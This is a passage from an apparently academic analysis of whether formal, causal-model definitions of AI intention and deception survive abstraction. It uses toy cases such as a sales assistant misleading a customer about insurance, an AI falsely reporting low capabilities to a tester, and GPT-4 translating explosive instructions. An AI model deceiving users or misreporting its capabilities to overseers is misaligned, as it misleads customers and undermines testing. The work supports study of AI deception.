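The signaller's own belief is vulnerable in the opposite direction. Suppose the assistant relies on a data feed that wrongly lists a product as having full cover. It sends its usual message and also decides whether to enclose a certificate of full cover. Enclosing the certificate adds 0.5 to the assistant's utility if the certificate is correct. The customer sees the certificate only after switching. The assistant encloses it, but would not have done so if it had observed that the cover was partial. This choice shows that the assistant believes the cover is full, so the case is an honest mistake like the umpire's.

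If we leave out the certificate by substituting the assistant's policy for it, the abstraction is exact, because the certificate affects only the assistant's utility. But the only decision left is a message that the assistant would have sent anyway, so by the behavioural test it no longer believes its own claim, and the honest mistake becomes a deception. Leaving out a variable can therefore create a deception, though it can't create an intention, because the definition of deception requires the signaller to lack a belief. Removing the decisions that reveal the target's belief erases a deception, and removing those that reveal the signaller's belief can create one.

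### Representing beliefs explicitly

An alternative is to put beliefs into the model instead of inferring them from decisions. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) point out in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* that in standard multi-agent models, all agents share correct beliefs about the game. Their version gives each agent a probability distribution over possible games, and each game specifies what its agents believe.

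In their example, an AI system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It reports high or low capabilities to a human, who decides whether to deploy it. The human already knows the system's capabilities and is testing its honesty. Deploying an honest system is worth 1 to the human, and deploying a dishonest one is worth −5. The system wrongly thinks that the human can't see its capabilities and that the human wants to deploy only weak systems. It therefore always reports low capabilities, and when they are high, the human declines to deploy it.

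We apply the three conditions to both games. In the game the system thinks it is playing, the human believes the report and deploys, so the system deceives the human whenever its capabilities are high. In the actual game, the human has no false belief, so the system only attempts to deceive. A single model in which the agents share correct beliefs can represent only one of these situations.

If the model represented beliefs explicitly, it would include the customer's belief that they have cover even if that belief affected no decision. The false-belief condition would then no longer depend on how we group the customer's decisions, though it would still depend on whether the model distinguishes full from partial cover. The modeller would also have to know what the agents believe, which the behavioural test was designed to avoid. But Ward, Toni and Belardinelli acknowledge that behaviour may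 not identify beliefs and intentions, and that the test loses precision by treating belief as all-or-nothing.

### What a coarse model has to keep

A verdict of deception carries over from a fine model to a coarse one if both agents choose optimally, break ties in the same way in both models, and the coarse model keeps:

- the proposition, so that no coarse value combines states in which φ is true with states in which it is false;
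- each decision of the signaller and the target as a separate variable, with the same options and observations;
- both agents' utilities, in the actual game and in the modified games in which one of them observes φ;
- every other outcome on a path from the signaller's decision to its utility, as a separate variable.

We can check the conditions for deception one at a time. The outcomes and utilities that determine what the signaller intends are the same in both models, so the verdict of intention is the same. In each modified game, an agent with the same options, observations and utilities makes the same choice, so the same agents believe φ in both models. The truth value of φ is also the same in both. These requirements are sufficient but not all necessary. For example, we could merge two of the customer's decisions if the assistant intended both and the false belief showed in both.

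The second and third requirements are demanding in practice because they concern the recipient. A model built to study an AI system's intentions can represent a customer as a fixed rule for responding to messages. A model built to study deception must also represent what the customer could have done with better information, and what that would have been worth.

### Definitions that do not require intent

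Some researchers leave out the intention condition. Ward and colleagues' 2024 paper on intention cites a definition of lying by Pacchiardi and co-authors that omits intent because intention is not clearly defined for language models. On a simple definition of this type, a speaker lies by asserting something false that they don't believe. In the sale, the verdict then depends only on the message, the cover and the assistant's belief, so merging the customer's decisions can't change it. The assistant lies in both models whenever the product has no cover. But merging full with partial cover still hides the lie, and leaving out the certificate still makes an honest mistake count as a lie.

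Under the 2022 definition, roughly, a signaller has an incentive to deceive a target about a variable if three things hold: the signaller's choice of policy affects the target's decision, that choice would have no effect if the target could observe the variable, and the target behaves differently from how it would with that observation. The definition refers to neither intention nor belief, and it counts some side-effects as deception. In one example, an AI system is rewarded for predicting a diamond's location in coordinates too precise for a human to understand. The human has to guess whether the diamond is in its vault, and the system has an incentive to deceive even though its reward doesn't depend on that guess.

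Under this definition, the assistant has no incentive to deceive in the sale, whether or not we merge the customer's decisions. This stability under abstraction is of little use, because the definition misses a plainly false claim in both models. Even a customer who can see that the product has cover cancels the old insurance only after receiving the discount and buying. The assistant therefore still influences both decisions when the customer knows the truth, so the second requirement fails. The 2022 paper notes this limitation, which arises whenever a signal influences the target in more than one way.

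Definitions of deception that leave out intent can also count too many things as deception. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a program that announces whether it will commit insider trading and whether it will admit it, deciding each announcement by a separate coin toss. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and won't admit it, and a definition based only on outputs would call this deceit. Shkolnikov accepts that broad behavioural definitions are useful for classifying risks, but considers them too coarse to explain why a system produced a falsehood.

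*AI Deception* (2025) takes an intermediate position, dropping intention but requiring that the signal induce false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. One way to make this precise is to hold the signaller's policy fixed and compare its utility when the receiver is misled and when the receiver knows the truth. In the war game, a weak signaller that defends gets 2 if the receiver is misled and 0 if the receiver knows it is weak. An assistant that claims full cover when the cover is partial gets 9 from a misled customer and −1 from an informed one. In the original sale, the assistant gets 9 either way, because an informed customer still buys. Shkolnikov proposes a related test, which checks whether a trading system favours false reports only when they protect its gains.

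This comparison gives the same result whether the customer makes two decisions or one, because merging the decisions doesn't change the assistant's utility in either the actual or the modified game. It distinguishes the sale, where the assistant gains nothing from the false belief, from the switch, where its whole gain depends on that belief. But it still requires a model in which the customer can learn the truth, so we can't use records that list cover only as "some" or "none" to work out what the assistant gained by calling partial cover full.

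## Verdicts when the abstraction is only approximate

Few coarse models of real systems are exact abstractions. Climate researchers have described El Niño with one variable for wind and one for sea surface temperature, each summarising measurements from a grid of locations in the Pacific. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use this model as their main example and note that it only approximates the actual outcomes. A readable model of a trained network will likewise be slightly wrong about the effects of some interventions. Since a verdict is either yes or no, a small numerical error either leaves it unchanged or reverses it.

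### Measuring the error of a map

Beckers and colleagues start from a distance between coarse states that the modeller has to choose. One option is to square the difference in each variable, multiply each square by a weight, add the results and take the square root. A modeller who doesn't care about a variable can give it a weight of 0.

For each fine intervention and setting, the two sides of the consistency equation each give a coarse state. The error of the map is the largest distance between these two states over all settings and allowed interventions, with the function σ that translates settings chosen to make this largest distance as small as possible. If the error is at most α, the coarse model is an approximate abstraction with error α. The abstraction is exact when α = 0.

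In the probabilistic version, Beckers and colleagues average the distance over settings but still use the intervention with the largest average distance. They also offer a version that averages over the fine interventions that could produce each coarse one. For example, setting a room to 70°F could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do that.

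The total error also depends on whether we simplify or approximate first. If we simplify exactly and then approximate the coarse model with error α, the total error is at most α, but if we approximate the fine model first, the map can enlarge the error. For example, in the election with 99 voters, a fine model that gets one vote wrong can produce the wrong winner.

Several later measures compare probability distributions instead of individual states. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ, and takes the worst case over interventions. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) aggregates the error over environments as well as interventions. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) points out that consistency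 under interventions ignores how often the variables at the top of the graph take each value. In its example, the abstraction error is zero but the information loss is about 0.44. These frequencies matter for intention because they determine expected utilities.

Comparing distributions can also miss a difference that intention depends on. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) compares the models in each exogenous setting, and notes that averaging over the settings first would test only the effects of interventions, not counterfactuals. Suppose a recommender gets a reward of 1 if the user watches, and showing comedy reduces its reward by 0.2. Half of users watch only drama and half watch only comedy. In a coarse model, a fair coin toss determines whether each user watches, whatever the recommender shows. In both models, the share of users who watch is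 one half whichever genre is shown, so the distributions agree under every intervention and comparing them gives an error of zero.

The recommender shows drama, which gives 0.5 in both models. In the fine model, showing comedy with drama fans guaranteed to watch gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the recommender intends drama fans to watch. In the coarse model, the same users watch either way, so the guarantee adds nothing to the 0.3 from showing comedy. The recommender therefore does not intend drama fans to watch in that model. Beckers and colleagues' distance would detect the mismatch because it compares the models setting by setting.

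### How much error an intention can tolerate

The definition of intention compares the utility of the actual policy with that of an alternative when some outcomes are guaranteed. If each expected utility in the coarse model is off by at most ε, their difference is off by at most 2ε. The comparison therefore gives the same result in both models whenever the true difference exceeds 2ε. The same threshold works when only the coarse model is available, because a coarse difference of more than 2ε must have the right sign.

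In the sale, the promotional message gives 9, while the plain message gives 10 with the purchase guaranteed and 0 without it. The smaller difference is 1, so the verdict on the purchase is certain to survive if ε is below 0.5. For the deceptive signaller in the war game, the honest policy is worth 0.1 less than always defending, but 0.1 more if the absence of an attack is guaranteed. The verdict of deception is therefore certain to survive only if ε is below 0.05.

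Minimality requires the same margin for every smaller set. Alice gets 9 from donating, 8 from refusing with two of her three benefits guaranteed, and 12 from refusing with all three guaranteed. Suppose the coarse model makes only one error: it gives 9.1 instead of 8 for refusing with the help and the reputation guaranteed, a state with no tax deduction. These two benefits now suffice, so the set of all three is no longer minimal, and under the coarse model Alice no longer intends the tax deduction.

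The error α of a map does not automatically provide a suitable ε. If utility has weight w in the distance, an error of α means the utility can be wrong by as much as α/√w. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the utility can be wrong by 1, which is too much for the sale. Error also enters through guarantees, which fix an outcome at the value the actual policy would have produced. If a coarse model mispredicts this value, it guarantees the wrong outcome, and ε has to cover the consequences.

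A worst-case bound over all settings and ordinary interventions also covers guarantees that apply only in chosen settings, because in any single setting such a guarantee amounts to an ordinary intervention on whichever variables it fixes there. If α is only an average over settings, a guarantee that fixes one value in some settings and does nothing in the others can be off by up to 2α. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends exact abstraction to interventions that replace one equation with another, but it doesn't deal with approximation. It also requires that the new equation use no causes the old one lacked, and a guarantee that depends on the whole setting can violate this requirement.

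### Ties

No positive ε is small enough if the true difference is zero, and zero differences are common. In Ward and colleagues' recommender example, always showing addictive content gives 1. Always showing comedy gives 0.5, because only comedy fans, who are half of all users, watch. If we guarantee that drama fans watch too, showing comedy also gives 1. That is just enough, so the recommender intends drama fans to watch. (We have to specify the alternative here. Matching each user's preference already gives 1 with nothing guaranteed, so a comparison with that policy reveals no intention.)

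Suppose the coarse model overstates the utility of the addictive policy by 0.01. No guarantee can raise the alternative's utility from 1 to 1.01, so under the coarse model the recommender no longer intends anyone to watch.

The tie occurs because the recommender's decision has no direct effect on utility. If we guarantee every outcome that affects utility, in every setting, the alternative differs from the actual policy only through the decision's direct effect on utility. In the sale, the promotional message directly lowers utility by 1, which is the whole difference between 10 and 9. The alternative can also do better if the guarantee leaves out something the agent dislikes, as when the five people on the trolley track are safe and nobody has to die, but in the recommender example nothing the recommender dislikes is left out.

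When two messages tie, a tiny error in the model can also create a verdict of intention. Suppose the promotional message is free, so that U = 10A, and an approximate model has U = 10A + 0.01I. In the approximate model, the promotional message gives 10.01. The plain message gives 10 with the purchase guaranteed, which no longer matches the promotional message, but it gives 10.01 if the cancellation is guaranteed as well. Under this model, the assistant therefore intends the customer to lose their cover, even though the model's utilities are off by at most 0.01.

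The same error creates an instrumental control incentive on the cancellation. A verdict of no incentive requires two expected utilities to be equal, so approximate numbers can establish that there is an incentive but not that there is none. The graph of the fine model can establish that there is none if it has no path from the decision through the variable to the utility.

Some ties don't affect the verdict. Suppose the sale has 1,000 equally likely settings, one for each of 1,000 customers, and sending the promotional message costs 1, as before. Guaranteeing the purchase for 900 customers gives the plain message a value of exactly 9, which ties with the promotional message, so the minimal choices are the groups of 900. If a coarse model overstates the promotional message's value by 0.05, the minimal choices are the groups of 905. Every customer still belongs to some minimal group, so the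 assistant still intends every purchase. The condition that differences exceed 2ε is therefore not necessary for a stable verdict, though it is sufficient.

### Wrong on one intervention in a hundred

An approximate model can have a low average error and still give the wrong verdict. Suppose researchers test such a model of the original sale on 100 interventions. It is exact on 99 of them, but when the customer receives the plain message, buys anyway and keeps the insurance, it gives a utility of 5 instead of 10. The average error is 0.05. If we took this as ε, the verdict would seem safe, because it would need a difference of only 0.1 and the true difference is 1.

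In the approximate model, guaranteeing the purchase gives the plain message a value of 5, which is less than 9. Guaranteeing both the purchase and the cancellation still gives it 10, so the two together form a minimal set. Under this model, the assistant therefore intends the loss of cover. The worst-case error is 5, which would have given the researchers reason not to trust the comparison.

Researchers could also easily neglect the faulty intervention. No policy of the assistant combines the plain message with a purchase, so ordinary sales records contain no examples of it. If the researchers weight interventions by how often they occur in practice, this one gets almost no weight, although the test for intention depends on it.

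### Merging values with different effects

Xia and Bareinboim use averages to interpret lossy maps, which merge values with different effects. In their example, two insurance companies sell three plans. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under the expensive plan and one cheap plan, but 0.1 under the other cheap plan. A data scientist who merges the two cheap plans can't say what effect "a cheap plan" has, because the abstract invariance condition fails.

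Their solution, a *projected abstraction*, treats an intervention on the coarse variable as a random choice among the corresponding fine interventions. The information lost in the merger becomes part of the coarse model's exogenous randomness. In the example, customers hold the two cheap plans equally often, so a claim under "a cheap plan" succeeds with probability 0.5. This answer is consistent for the population, but no individual plan has this success rate.

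A question about intention concerns the particular plan that the agent's policy produced. Suppose a broker gets 1 if a client's claim succeeds, and pays 0.1 to place the client in the good cheap plan. Without the broker's help, the client has no plan and no successful claim. Placing the client gives the broker 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the good plan were guaranteed, doing nothing would give 0.9, which is more than 0.8, so getting the client into this plan is part of the broker's reason for acting. A coarse model that merges the cheap plans can guarantee only "a cheap plan". Doing nothing would then give 0.5, which is less than 0.8. So even if the coarse model gets the broker's actual result of 0.8 right, it implies that the broker intended the claim to succeed but did not intend the client to have the plan, which was the means to that end.

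### Tolerating a small shortfall

We could try to make the definition less sensitive by letting the alternative fall short of the actual policy by a small amount δ. With δ = 0.02, the definition again attributes the intention to the recommender, because the alternative's 1 is within 0.02 of the actual policy's 1.01 and no smaller guarantee brings the alternative within that margin.

However, a fixed tolerance misses intentions behind small gains. Suppose addictive content raises the share of users who watch by one percentage point. The alternative is then within 0.02 of the actual policy even when no outcome is guaranteed, so the recommender counts as intending nothing. On a platform with 100 million users, it would have gained a million viewers unintentionally.

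A fixed tolerance can also make trivial benefits count as intended. Suppose a promotional message leads to a purchase worth 0.51 and a click worth 0.02. Sending it subtracts 0.02, so the total is 0.51. Under the strict definition, guaranteeing the purchase alone suffices, so the click is a side-effect. With δ = 0.5, an alternative needs to be worth only 0.01 to suffice. The plain message with a guaranteed click is worth 0.02, so the click counts as intended, even though the assistant would still do far better by sending the promotional message if the click were guaranteed.

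Setting δ to a fraction of the actual policy's advantage over the alternative, say 5 per cent, removes both problems but leaves others. Suppose the assistant earns 0.3 whenever a customer cancels their insurance, so that U = 10A + 0.3I − 0.1D. The promotional message gives a utility of 10.2. The plain message gives 10 if the purchase is guaranteed, and 10.3 if the cancellation is guaranteed too. Under the strict definition, the assistant intends both outcomes. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, guaranteeing the purchase alone is enough, so the cancellation counts as a side-effect, although the assistant profits from it.

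The tolerant definition also loses its connection to behaviour. If the purchase were guaranteed, an optimal assistant would still send the promotional message to gain the extra 0.2, so the purchase alone does not explain what it does. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is close enough to robustly optimal for their two definitions of intention to be approximately equivalent. Ties make this doubtful, because an agent that is only within 0.01 of optimal can respond to a tie either way.

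A better option is to keep the strict definition and allow a third answer, "undetermined", when a difference the verdict depends on is within 2ε. Knowing the fine model's structure can sometimes resolve such cases. For example, an analyst who knows that the recommender's utility depends only on whether the user watches can conclude that the tie is exact and that the recommender intends drama fans to watch.

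### Does the best choice survive?

Research on decision-making gives some explicit bounds on ε. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown random rewards, using a fine and a coarse causal model of the same problem. Let e be the largest Wasserstein distance between the reward distributions that the two routes produce, and let s be the largest distortion of the rewards caused by the map itself. The expected reward of an action then differs between the models by at most e + s. The bound requires the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the rewards are. If the actions include the guarantees we want to test, we can use e + s as ε.

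Even when e is zero, the best action in the fine model need not correspond to the best one in the coarse model. An action that always gives a reward of 0.5 is better than one that gives 0 or 0.9 with equal probability, which averages 0.45. Suppose the coarse model records the reward of 0.5 as 0.4 and leaves the others unchanged. The order of the rewards is the same and the two routes agree, but the second action now has the higher average reward in the coarse model. This can't happen if the gap between the best action and every other is more than 2(e + s).

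*Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) handles this uncertainty by keeping several candidates. It shows that the best fine action always corresponds to a coarse action within 2(e + s) of the coarse optimum. The algorithm tries out actions in the coarse model, which is quicker to run, discards those that fall further behind, and tests the rest in the fine model. Dyer and colleagues applied it to simulated epidemics in which an agent chose which community to lock down, using a coarse model that merged communities into larger ones. With a small enough threshold, the algorithm lost less reward than a standard method that used only the fine model. They acknowledge that e and s may be unknown in practice. An analyst of intentions could similarly use the coarse model to list every set of outcomes that comes within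 2ε of sufficing, and then check only those in the fine model.

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied a related problem, in which an agent treats similar states as identical. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) proves bounds on the utility lost under four types of approximate abstraction. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that finding an exact abstraction often requires solving for optimal behaviour first, which defeats the purpose of abstracting.

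Small errors can accumulate over time. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) bounds the error in the estimated value of acting optimally by the sum of a learning error and an abstraction error, divided by 1 − γ, where the discount factor γ determines how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the bound allows an abstraction error of 0.001 to become an error of 0.1 in the estimated value, even if the learning error is zero. The definition of intention compares optimal behaviour in the original problem with a rejected policy in a modified problem where some outcomes are guaranteed, and the theorem covers only the first.

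A bound on lost utility also does little to constrain which policy the agent will follow. An approximate model could lead the recommender to switch from matching users' preferences to showing addictive content without losing any utility.

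## Whether the agent's own model settles the right level

A defender of the definition of intention can reject the counterexamples by arguing that the variables in the definition should be the agent's own. An agent's intentions are its reasons for choosing a policy. Those reasons depend on what it expects each option to bring about, and it can only expect outcomes that it represents. If the sales assistant represents the purchase and the cancellation separately, the fine model is right and the model with the merged reaction R is wrong for this purpose. More generally, when two models disagree, at least one of them misdescribes the agent.

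Both published definitions support this reply. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention relative to an *epistemic state*. This state consists of the causal models and exogenous settings the agent considers possible, a probability for each, and a utility for each possible outcome of the whole model. Ward and colleagues distinguish a subjective model of the agent's beliefs from an objective model of the actual environment. They call the subjective reading standard for intention and use the objective one to infer intentions from behaviour.

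Most people would agree that an agent's reasons depend on its beliefs. But an agent may not have a single list of variables, and even if it does, an observer may not be able to find it.

### Louis and the pedestrian

The usual example comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. In Ward and colleagues' subjective model, which represents Louis's view of the case, the uncle and the pedestrian are separate variables. Moving to the objective model merges them into one, because they are the same man.

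We can add numbers to see what the merger does. Let D be 1 if Louis hits the pedestrian, treating this as an option he could have chosen. Let P be 1 if the pedestrian dies, N be 1 if the uncle dies, and E be 1 if they are the same man. The uncle's death is worth 10 to Louis, and a pedestrian's death costs him 1:

- P = D
- N = P × E
- U = 10N − P

Louis is sure that E = 0, so he expects a utility of −1 from hitting the pedestrian and 0 from avoiding him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an act as intended only if its expected utility is at least as high as every alternative's, so hitting the pedestrian is not an intended act. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, Louis intends no outcome, because avoiding the pedestrian is already better without any outcome being guaranteed.

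In the true model, one variable represents the death of the one man, which is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Hitting him gives 9, and if his death is guaranteed, avoiding him also gives 9, so Louis intends the death. The merger seems to have created this intention, and using Louis's own model seems to remove it.

However, moving from Louis's model to the true one both corrects his belief and merges P with N. Suppose we first correct only his belief, by setting E to 1. Hitting the pedestrian now gives 9. Avoiding him gives 9 if the pedestrian's death is guaranteed, because the uncle dies too, and 10 if only the uncle's death is guaranteed. Louis therefore already intends both deaths, and merging P with N afterwards makes no difference. We need separate variables only to express his mistake. In the sale, the assistant's beliefs are correct in both models, so there is no such mistake to correct.

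The example therefore supports using the agent's beliefs, but it doesn't show that we must use the agent's list of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer better evidence for that when they remark that, in the looping trolley problem, a single variable for the hit and the death suits someone who can't imagine one without the other. But their notion of an epistemic state doesn't explain where the list comes from. For simplicity, they assume that all the models an agent considers possible have the same variables, so the modeller has to choose these first.

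Even if we knew the agent's variables, the verdict could be implausible. In the earlier example, the assistant's message leads to a purchase with utility 10 and a complaint with utility −9. If the assistant itself represented these as one event, the defender would have to accept that it intends no outcome, even though it chooses the message by comparing utilities.

### What did GPT-4 think it was translating?

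An observer has to infer the agent's variables from its behaviour or its internal workings. Ward and colleagues studied the behaviour of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They gave it a prompt, added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and checked whether its response changed. In one test, they instructed it to make the user say "banana", and it dropped hints. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. They knew which variable to test because they had written it into the instructions.

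In another test, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical attention. But the added sentence implies that the user has sought help, that an ambulance is coming, and that treatment will soon be available. The response would probably have changed whichever of these was GPT-4's reason for its first answer, so the test can't distinguish between them.

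In the hardest case, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make C-4, because it changed its policy once that outcome was guaranteed.

Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, just as Louis didn't connect the pedestrian with his uncle. In that case, it didn't intend to teach anyone to make explosives. Alternatively, it may have known what the text was about, but the explicit mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. The original translation may then have been intentional.

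The added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, since it changed GPT-4's beliefs on one interpretation and its goals on the other. A request that named C-4 without claiming prior knowledge would help isolate the effect of the name, but GPT-4 would presumably refuse it on both interpretations. A better test might be to add "I already know how to do what this text describes". If GPT-4 still translated the text, we would have evidence that the user's knowledge wasn't its reason, but we still wouldn't know whether it had represented that knowledge as knowledge of explosives.

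The observer also has to choose how finely to describe the response. A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so Ward and colleagues count its policy as changed only if its output changes in meaning. They acknowledge that this can be hard to judge and that it is unclear how far the notion of a policy applies to language models.

### Finding the agent before finding its model

The defender also assumes that we know which part of the system is the agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a strip of three squares and can go left or right. It slips in the wrong direction with probability 0.25, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability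 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it tries to go right, and 0.3 if it tries to go left. If we move the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, these numbers swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left.

To represent such changes, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the ordinary one depends on its causes. Their algorithm intervenes on the mechanism variables to identify decisions and utilities. Roughly, a decision is a variable whose mechanism adapts for the sake of the variable's effects, and a utility is a variable that some decision responds to even when the utility has no further effects.

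The results depend on which variables we include. Kenton and colleagues point out that if we leave out a utility, the algorithm will label its causes as utilities, and if we leave out a decision, the algorithm will label the variables that decision affects as decisions. They conclude that what counts as a decision or a utility is "frame-dependent", where a frame is a choice of variables. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agency. If we leave U out of the sale example, the assistant's goal appears to be the purchase in the fine model but the whole reaction R in the coarse one. The choice of variables can therefore affect what the agent seems to want as well as what it seems to intend.

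MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that relabelling a variable can change whether Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent, even when the variables stay the same. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse sees where the cheese is before it moves. The algorithm finds an agent if we label the cheese's location as a mechanism but not if we treat it as an ordinary variable, although the two causal models are essentially the same. They object that nothing in the theory determines which variables are mechanisms.

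Their alternative doesn't need such labels. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores log 2, or about 0.69. But this score also depends on the variables we choose. We could miss a goal by leaving out the relevant variable, and a deterministic system gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. In the sale, the assistant always sends the promotional message, so it scores 0.69 for the purchase, for the cancellation and for the merged reaction. The merger doesn't change the score because the purchase and the cancellation already had the same one.

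The agent can also include more than the system we want to judge. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, since the trained policy is frozen and only retraining would change it. If our sales assistant were such a system, "the agent's own variables" would be those of the assistant and its training process together. A training algorithm that receives only a reward for each sale doesn't represent purchases and cancellations separately.

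### What a capable agent has to represent

An agent's competence may reveal its model. Ward and colleagues support their behavioural definition with a result proved in Richens and Everitt's *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). As Ward and colleagues summarise it, we can infer the correct causal model of the environment from the behaviour of an agent that responds optimally to every intervention, and an approximately optimal agent encodes an approximate model.

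An agent's behaviour doesn't by itself determine how fine its model is. Ward and colleagues describe behaviour as a function from interventions on a given model to policies, so the observer has already chosen the variables. If the assistant responds optimally to every intervention on A and I, it also responds optimally to every intervention on R, because setting R is the same as setting both A and I. The observer could therefore recover the fine model by intervening on A and I, or the coarse one by intervening on R, and both models would be correct.

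An agent that represented only R would behave differently under some of the finer interventions. If the customer's insurer goes bankrupt, an assistant with separate variables keeps sending the promotional message. An assistant that can't separate the two reactions might treat the loss of cover as evidence that the customer has already bought. It would then send the plain message and get 0 instead of 9. If the assistant passes this test, we know it can distinguish the purchase from the cancellation.

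Competence can therefore set a minimum level of detail. But an agent may be able to draw a distinction without using it in a particular decision. GPT-4 clearly recognised C-4 once the user had named it, but that doesn't show whether it recognised the explosive while translating.

### Letting the purpose decide

Another view is that the right level depends on what the inquirer wants to know. Kenton and colleagues come close to this view when they recommend variables that represent aspects of the environment "we are concerned with" and that we know how to measure and set. They also recommend that each variable's values cover every possibility without overlapping, and that no value of one variable rule out a value of another. The two-valued version of R fails these conditions because it leaves out possible reactions, but both the pair (A, I) and the separate variables A and I meet them. Someone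 concerned about lost insurance cover would choose the separate variables, whether or not the assistant represents them.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take a similar view of blame. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may prescribe a fatal drug because he didn't read the warnings. They argue that we shouldn't use the agent's own probabilities in either case. For the doctor, we should use the probabilities he would have had if he had read the relevant literature. One could likewise require a sales assistant to distinguish a purchase from a loss of insurance and blame it on that basis.

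Their measure of blame is also less sensitive to merging. It takes the increase in the outcome's probability from choosing an act over an alternative, and reduces this if the alternative is costlier. The promotional message raises the probability of lost cover from 0 to 1. If we don't count the lost sale as a cost of sending the plain message, the assistant's degree of blameworthiness is 1 in both the fine and the coarse model.

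This approach is harder to extend to intention. We can blame the doctor for failing to read the warnings, but he didn't intend the patient's death. If we replace his model with the one he should have had, we can no longer explain why he prescribed the drug. We can use a purpose to choose which outcomes to ask about, but the answer still has to depend on how the agent made its choice.

### Requiring stability under refinement

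We could instead accept a verdict of intention only if it survives in every finer model. This test rejects the verdict that the assistant intends the customer to buy and cancel, because separating A from I reverses it. But it also rejects more reasonable verdicts. Suppose we split the purchase into the customer's payment and the delivery of the product, and only the payment affects the assistant's utility. The assistant then intends the payment, but the delivery is a side-effect, so the verdict that it intends the purchase as a whole fails the test.

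A weaker rule would require only that some part of the outcome remain intended. The purchase would then pass because of the payment. But buying and cancelling would also pass, because of the purchase, so the rule would no longer exclude the verdict it was meant to exclude.

The result also depends on how we refine the model. With two policies and no randomness, splitting a variable can remove an intention, while restoring a variable we had left out can reveal intentions, as with Alice's tax deduction, but cannot remove them.

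Including both levels in one causal graph also raises a technical difficulty, because A and I completely determine R. *Factored space models* (2024) observes that when some variables are deterministic functions of others, there is generally no causal graph that implies exactly the statistical independences in the data. It proposes a different mathematical structure that can represent several levels at once. A definition of intention for that structure would still have to specify which outcomes we can guarantee separately.

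Louis's case presents a more basic problem. The uncle and the pedestrian are the same man, however finely we describe the collision. If we assume that Louis knows this, some part of the outcome counts as intended at every level of detail. That verdict is stable under the weaker rule, but it is wrong because Louis doesn't know whom he has hit.

The defender could combine the two approaches by keeping the agent's beliefs and refining its model to include exactly the distinctions it can draw. For an assistant that can tell a purchase from a cancellation, this rule gives the fine model, in which the loss of cover is a side-effect. But the terror bomber can also tell the appearance of death from death itself, so the same rule implies that he doesn't intend to kill anyone.

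## Abstraction maps between trained networks and readable models

Researchers can investigate which outcomes a trained network represents separately by pairing the variables of a coarse causal model with the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They then intervene on both the model and the network and count how often the two agree. If two pairings could score equally well but lead to opposite verdicts of intention, a good score would not show which verdict is right.

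### One interchange intervention, step by step

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Participants see two pairs of objects and judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious coarse model has one variable, B1, for whether the first pair matches and another, B2, for whether the second does. It outputs 1 if B1 = B2 and 0 otherwise.

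We can adapt their example of a small network that works this way. Its inputs x1 to x4 are each 0 or 1. Two hidden units compute max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1), which are both 0 exactly when x1 = x2, so we pair these units with B1. Two more units do the same for x3 and x4, and we pair them with B2. The network outputs max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)), where p is the sum of the first two units and q is the sum of the other two. This output is 0 when both pairs of inputs match or neither does, and positive otherwise.

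An interchange intervention replaces part of the network's state on one input, the base, with its state on another, the source:

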